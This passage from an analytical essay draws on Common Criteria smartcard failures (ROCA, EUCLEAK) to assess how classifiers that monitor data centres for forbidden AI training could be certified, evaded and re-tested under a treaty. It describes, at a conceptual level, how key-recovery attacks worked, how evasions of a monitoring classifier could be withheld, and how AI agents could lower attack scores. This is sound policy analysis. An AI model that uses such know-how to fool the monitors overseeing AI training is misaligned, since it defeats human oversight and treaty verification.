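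*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*).

*M* is a fixed product of small primes, so only *k* and *a* vary from key to key. This probably sped up key generation on a slow chip, but it left too few possible primes. A prime in a 512-bit key was one of about 2⁹⁹ numbers, when it should have been one of roughly 2²⁵⁶. For a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, finding the primes takes at most 100 years on one processor core and about half that on average. An attacker who split the work across 1,000 cores would need about 18 days on average.

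The library was in devices certified at EAL 5 with additional requirements. Its flaw had existed since 2012 or earlier, and Infineon learned of it in February 2017. Nemec and colleagues noticed odd statistics in large numbers of keys exported from the cards and reconstructed the pattern from the keys, without seeing the code. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had an identity card with a vulnerable key.

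The second flaw lasted longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, attacked Infineon's version of ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. The chip picks a new secret number *k* for each signature and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the owner's permanent private key and the other values are public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get *d*. On Infineon's chips, the time needed to compute *k*⁻¹ depended on *k*, and a probe held just above the chip could pick up the difference. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to protect it.

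Roche counts about 80 evaluations of the chips and the faulty part of the library at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 between 2010 and 2024. He found the flaw in a two-year project with long pauses. He first studied a cheap programmable card with a similar chip, on which he could choose the key, and then extracted a key from a YubiKey, a device for logging in to websites. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000, though he is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope in the basic equipment would have been enough. An attacker needs the opened device for a few minutes and then up to a day of computing.

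Neither paper gives an attack-potential score, but the current smartcard table allows a rough estimate:

| Phase | ROCA, 2048-bit key | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | over four months 6; expert 5; standard equipment 1 | over four months 6; expert 5; specialised equipment 3 |
| Exploitation | under a month 6; proficient 2; standard equipment 2 | a day 3; expert 4; specialised equipment 4 |
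| Total | 22 | 25 |
| Highest level the product could hold | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Nemec and colleagues do not state how long they worked, so the estimate uses the highest score for time. If ROCA also required experts in several fields and specialised equipment in both phases, its total would be 28. With the cheaper oscilloscope and a proficient person following the script, EUCLEAK would score 19. All these totals are below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires, so the laboratories would have given a lower grade under the same scoring method if they had known about the attacks.

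It is unclear whether the laboratories could see the source code. Nemec and colleagues wrote that Infineon supplied its RSA library without the source code, even for certification. Roche writes that laboratories have access to the source code during an evaluation. If Roche is right, the laboratories that examined the ECDSA library missed a flaw that an outsider found with less information.

Nemec and colleagues also object that certification "rewards" secrecy, because design information that is hard to get adds points to the rating. Secrecy may stop some attackers, but it also delays honest researchers who would report a flaw, while more people buy the product. This is another reason to score a classifier as if the evader can read it.

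Other certified products have failed besides those affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues recovered private keys (at least 184, according to Nemec and colleagues) from Taiwan's national identity cards. In 2021, Roche's company, NinjaLab, extracted keys from a Google login device with an NXP chip after about ten hours of access. Some attacks take much less skill. Other researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

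### Few failures among many certificates

A defender of certification can reply that these are a handful of cases among thousands of certificates, and can cite *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) for figures. The paper's program matched certificates on the Common Criteria portal with the main American database of published vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones, or about 7% of the total.

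However, the program could match only 684 certificates to products in the database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. That share probably overstates the rate for all certified products, since a product is more likely to get an entry if somebody has reported a flaw in it. The 7% is probably too low, because it counts every product without an entry as free of known flaws.

The count is least reliable for smartcards, the products with the highest ratings. The program found only two distinct flaws in them, affecting 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smartcard industry does not mainly use this database to report vulnerabilities. Roche later counted about 80 evaluations for EUCLEAK alone, so a single unreported flaw can change the total substantially.

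Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with higher AVA_VAN levels, excluding smartcards, had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relationship, was −0.08 for the number of vulnerabilities and −0.34 for their average severity. Products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The difference in severity may partly reflect differences between types of product, since a simple device is easier to certify at a high level than an operating system.

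Most certified products have no published break, as the defender replies, but their certificates should not be counted as separate successes, because evaluations are far from independent. If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent chance *c* of finding the EUCLEAK flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be (1 − *c*)⁸⁰, which is below 5% for any *c* above about 3.7%. Either each laboratory had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the laboratories repeated one another's omissions. Repetition seems likely, because a re-certification builds on earlier work and testers use the same catalogue of attacks. A treaty body should not assume that a second evaluation of a classifier doubles the evidence.

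Patel (2026), a former evaluator, sorts recurring problems in Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*. The paper traces seven of them to vendor decisions, such as drawing the product's boundary too narrowly, and the other two to the certification model itself. One is that vulnerability analysis has limits on its time and on the attacker it assumes, while real attackers have no such limits. The other is that the certificate stays the same while the product and its settings change.

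Patel worked at one American laboratory from 2019 to 2021 and makes no claim about how often each problem occurs. Vulnerability analysis is also the class furthest from his experience. His account still helps explain how a product can pass honestly and remain weak. For instance, testers check a list of requirements one at a time, and nobody has to test how the functions interact. Testers who followed the same procedure for a classifier would test each disguise separately and miss combinations. Testers also tend to test least where testing is hardest, although the certificate gives the same verdict for every requirement.

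### How a rating ages

Most certificates expire; the German passport chip's does so after five years. Vendors can also submit the product for a new evaluation, which should catch attacks published since the last one but offers much less protection against unpublished attacks. The version of the Infineon chip used in the YubiKey received five certificates between 2014 and 2022, all with the flawed library.

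Products also change after certification. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers must choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and the patched version, which the certificate does not cover. Vendors can extend a certificate to minor changes through a *maintenance update*, without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 of these updates for products with newly disclosed vulnerabilities. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In several others, the vendor argued that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product and gave its reasons in a report that the public can't read.

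A classifier would have this problem more often, because inspectors should retrain it whenever they learn of a new disguise. Janovsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of trust* that a significant update to a certified product normally requires another formal evaluation. If an evaluation takes three months and inspectors retrain the classifier every month, the certificate will always describe an old version. Patel suggests that certifiers could approve the process that produces new versions, and test a sample of them, when software changes constantly. For a classifier, that would mean certifying the training data, the retraining procedure and the tests that each version must pass. The parties would then have to accept that no laboratory had attacked the version in use.

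After a flaw is found, the people who rely on the product still have to learn about it. In June 2017 an Austrian company affected by ROCA sent EU governments a memo that named two vulnerable products. Estonia's government did not realize that its identity cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem through the public certificates, starting from the two products in the memo. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library.

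Treaty inspectors could avoid this by keeping a list of all classifiers that share code or training data, even if they have different names and separate certificates.

### What AI does to the score

AI can lower an attack's score by saving time and by replacing expertise. There is already a good deal of evidence for both in ordinary software. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) quotes CERT-EU's warning that the newest models combine separate flaws into attacks that "previously required deep specialist knowledge".

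ENISA also cites a company that recorded about 80 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When the company started using tools based on the most capable AI models, the figure rose to about 500 a day. That company may be unusual, and flaws in ordinary software are easier to find than flaws in a well-protected chip. But disguising a workload is mostly programming. An AI agent can write a variant, run it against a copy of the classifier, read the score and try again, so evading a classifier may be more like finding software flaws than physically attacking a smartcard.

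Suppose that experts in several fields once needed three months to evade a classifier that they could read and rehearse against freely. This attack scores 18 points in the generic table, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3. If a proficient person with an AI agent can now do the same in two weeks, expertise falls to 3 points and time to 2, for a total of 5, and the classifier fails every level.

The total also depends on how testers score the AI model used in the evasion. A model that anyone can rent is standard equipment and adds no points. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly, and under the generic table, equipment under distribution controls counts as bespoke, which adds 7 points. The evasion would then score 12, enough for AVA_VAN.2. In July 2026, ENISA expected models with downloadable weights to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. Once anyone can download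 such a model, the score drops to 5, even though the classifier and the evasion method haven't changed.

Certification bodies have begun to discuss how AI assistance affects attack-potential ratings. In May 2026, O'Donoghue of GlobalPlatform marked AI agents as a "new topic" under the time factor. The International Common Criteria Conference, held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026, scheduled a panel on AI's effects on evaluation, including how to calculate attack potential. ICCC's *Panel* (2026) also lists the risk that evaluators who rely on AI will lose their skills. Neither the 2022 generic table nor the smartcard table has an entry for AI assistance yet, so testers have to fit it into the existing factors, and two laboratories could easily do so differently.

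One answer is to give the laboratory the same tools. If testers run the strongest available models against the classifier for three months, they will probably find many of the evasions that a state could find with such models. The certificate should then name the models and state how much computation the testers used, and the rating should expire when much stronger models appear, even if its printed expiry date has not passed. The classifier would probably need re-testing several times a year. A state may also have access to models that the laboratory does not, in which case even an up-to-date rating would be too high.

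### Who pays the laboratory, and who recognizes its work

Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation, which usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Economists have long pointed out that this creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that finds too many problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Patel adds that the danger is greatest in vulnerability analysis, because nobody can prescribe how to find an unknown flaw. The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The certification body reviews the work, but it can't easily tell whether an evaluator who found nothing looked hard enough.

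Under a treaty, the incentives would be worse in one respect. Ordinary customers want the product to be secure, but a state that plans to cheat wants a weak classifier with a high rating. The classifier's developer also wants a high rating, so both would be satisfied with a lenient laboratory. The parties could pay for evaluations from a common fund and assign laboratories by lot, so that neither the developer nor the inspected state chooses the tester. That would remove the commercial pressure on the laboratory, but its staff might still favor their own country.

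Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement must recognize one another's certificates, but only up to a limited level of assurance. By March 2021, the arrangement had 31 members, according to Sun and colleagues. Seventeen issued certificates, and the other 14 only accepted them. The arrangement's 2014 text covers evaluations up to EAL 2, or up to EAL 4 for products that follow a protection profile developed jointly for use across the member countries. EAL 2 includes only AVA_VAN.2, which requires resistance to the weakest class of attacker. So not every member has to recognize a passport chip's AVA_VAN.5 rating. Some European countries have a separate agreement that covers higher levels for smartcards.

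Common Criteria sets a discouraging precedent for a treaty between rivals, which would need classifiers rated against strong attackers. Its members are mostly on good terms and the products are commercial, but the members still don't promise to trust one another's laboratories to judge whether a product resists such attackers.

When Sun and colleagues published their survey in 2022, neither China nor Russia belonged to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. China had its own national version of the standard, GB/T 18336, and Russia used Common Criteria in a national scheme. Chinese and Western evaluators would therefore share much of their vocabulary, which would help in negotiating a table of points, but a common standard would not give either side a reason to believe the other's results.

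The rules are also unsettled within the West. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanied a January 2026 proposal to replace the law behind the EU's certification framework. The United States and Europe already evaluate products differently. The American scheme no longer uses EAL grades. Products must match a protection profile exactly, and testers follow prescribed steps for each requirement. To analyze vulnerabilities, testers search for known flaws and test for any potential flaws they find, assuming an attacker with Basic attack potential. European laboratories still award graded levels, and at the higher levels testers must devise their own attacks.

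The American approach is attractive for a treaty because, once the parties agree on a list of disguises and a required detection rate for each, either side can run the tests and should get the same result. Neither has to trust the other's judgement about expertise or effort. But an evader can read the list and use a disguise that isn't on it. Patel makes a related point about machine learning in general, that prescribed tests work when a vendor can list what the product does, but nobody can list everything a trained classifier will do.

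The European approach can reveal attacks that aren't on any list, but its results depend on the testers' skill, and the other side can't verify a report that they found nothing. The parties could combine it with a fixed set of tests. Every version of the classifier would have to pass the fixed tests, and attacks by skilled teams would determine its rating. Rivals could accept each other's results more easily for the fixed tests than for the attacks.

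### Evasions that an evaluator keeps secret

Evaluators who test chips for banks have little to gain from hiding a flaw, apart from the few who might sell it. But if an evaluator works for a government that is party to the treaty and finds a way to disguise workloads from the classifier, the evaluator may have a reason to hide it, because the government may want to use it.

Under a treaty that binds both sides, the same classifier may monitor both sides' data centers. A state that intends to comply should therefore report any evasion it finds, because reporting it stops the rival from using it, but a state that wants to keep the option of cheating should stay silent. The evasions in the laboratory's report will then come mostly from states that were not going to use them.

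Withholding evasions biases the rating upward. Suppose testers find three evasions that score 12, 19 and 26 points in the generic table. If they report all three, the lowest score sets the grade and the classifier qualifies only for AVA_VAN.2. If they withhold the two easiest and report the third, it appears to qualify for AVA_VAN.5. Testers could miss any of the three by accident, but a state has the strongest reason to hide the easiest ones. Taking part in the evaluation would also give the state's experts months of practice against the classifier, at the treaty's expense.

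A secret way to evade the classifier only needs to last until the training run ends. If there is a 50% chance each year that someone else discovers and reports it, a six-month run has a 71% chance (0.5^0.5) of finishing first. The flaws in Infineon's chips went unreported for much longer than six months, although many people had good reasons to look for them. Stored recordings make the secret less valuable, because inspectors can search them again once they learn of the evasion. But if they learn of it after the run ends, the state already has the model.

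The two sides could test the classifier in a joint laboratory, on machines that record every run. Each side would then get a copy of almost any disguise the other tried, which would make the results more credible and let each side judge how seriously the other is working. But a specialist could contribute weaker ideas to the joint effort and save a promising one to try at home on a private copy of the classifier. A joint laboratory can't prevent this if both sides can read the classifier, as they probably must.

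**Parallel evaluations.** Each side could instead test separately, deposit a sealed list of the evasions it found, and open the lists at the same time. The overlap would provide a rough estimate of how many evasions exist, using a method that biologists apply to animal populations. Suppose side A reports 12 evasions, side B reports 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's evasions. If B is equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are half of the total, so there are about

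12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The lists contain 16 different evasions between them, which leaves about 4 that neither side reported.

Withholding evasions at random has little effect on the estimate. If B hides half of its list at random, it reports 5 evasions, of which about 3 are also on A's list, and the estimate is still 12 × 5 / 3 = 20. But B will try to hide the evasions that A is least likely to find. If it guesses perfectly and reports only the 6 that A also found, the estimate is 12 × 6 / 6 = 12, and nothing seems to be missing. Shared blind spots also lower the estimate, because both sides find the same easy evasions and overlook the same hard ones. A high estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than a low estimate is as reassurance.

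If both sides evaluate a classifier in parallel, the treaty could adopt the lower of the two ratings. A state then couldn't get a weak classifier approved by failing to report flaws that the other side had found. A state might abuse this rule by falsely claiming to have found an evasion, to block a classifier that works too well. Requiring a demonstration would prevent this, because a disguise is a program. The other side can run it, check that it really trains a model, and see whether the classifier raises an alarm.

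A treaty body could pay anyone who submits a working evasion. The reward is unlikely to persuade a government to disclose its own method if it values a secret training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could persuade independent researchers to submit theirs, and their discoveries would shorten the time that the government's method stays secret. Rahman and Tajdari have already published their classifier and invited attacks, so a reward programme could begin in much the same way.

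Software companies have had mixed experience with rewards lately. ENISA reports that a large number of AI-written reports, many of them poor, led one platform to pause new submissions to a major reward programme, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their disclosure programme in January 2026. According to industry representatives, the quality of AI reports has since improved considerably. A classifier programme would be easier to manage, because a computer can check most submissions just by running the submitted program, measuring how much useful training took place and recording the classifier's output.

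Someone must also decide who learns of a successful submission, and when. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about ROCA eight months before they made it public, and Roche gave Infineon more than four months. These delays let a manufacturer prepare a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. Under a treaty, the organizations that need early warning may include both states' laboratories, which could exploit the flaw themselves, and eight months is long enough for a forbidden training run. Submissions should therefore go first to a small technical staff that can retrain the classifier within days, and then to both governments at the same time. Even then, an evader could compare the old and new versions of the classifier to work out which disguise the update was meant to catch, as attackers already do with software patches, and use it at any site that hadn't yet installed the update.

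Of the three arrangements, parallel evaluation seems the most useful between rivals because neither side has to trust the other's good faith. Rewards would add searchers who have no interest in keeping the secret. A joint laboratory could run the agreed tests and confirm demonstrations, the tasks where its complete records matter most.
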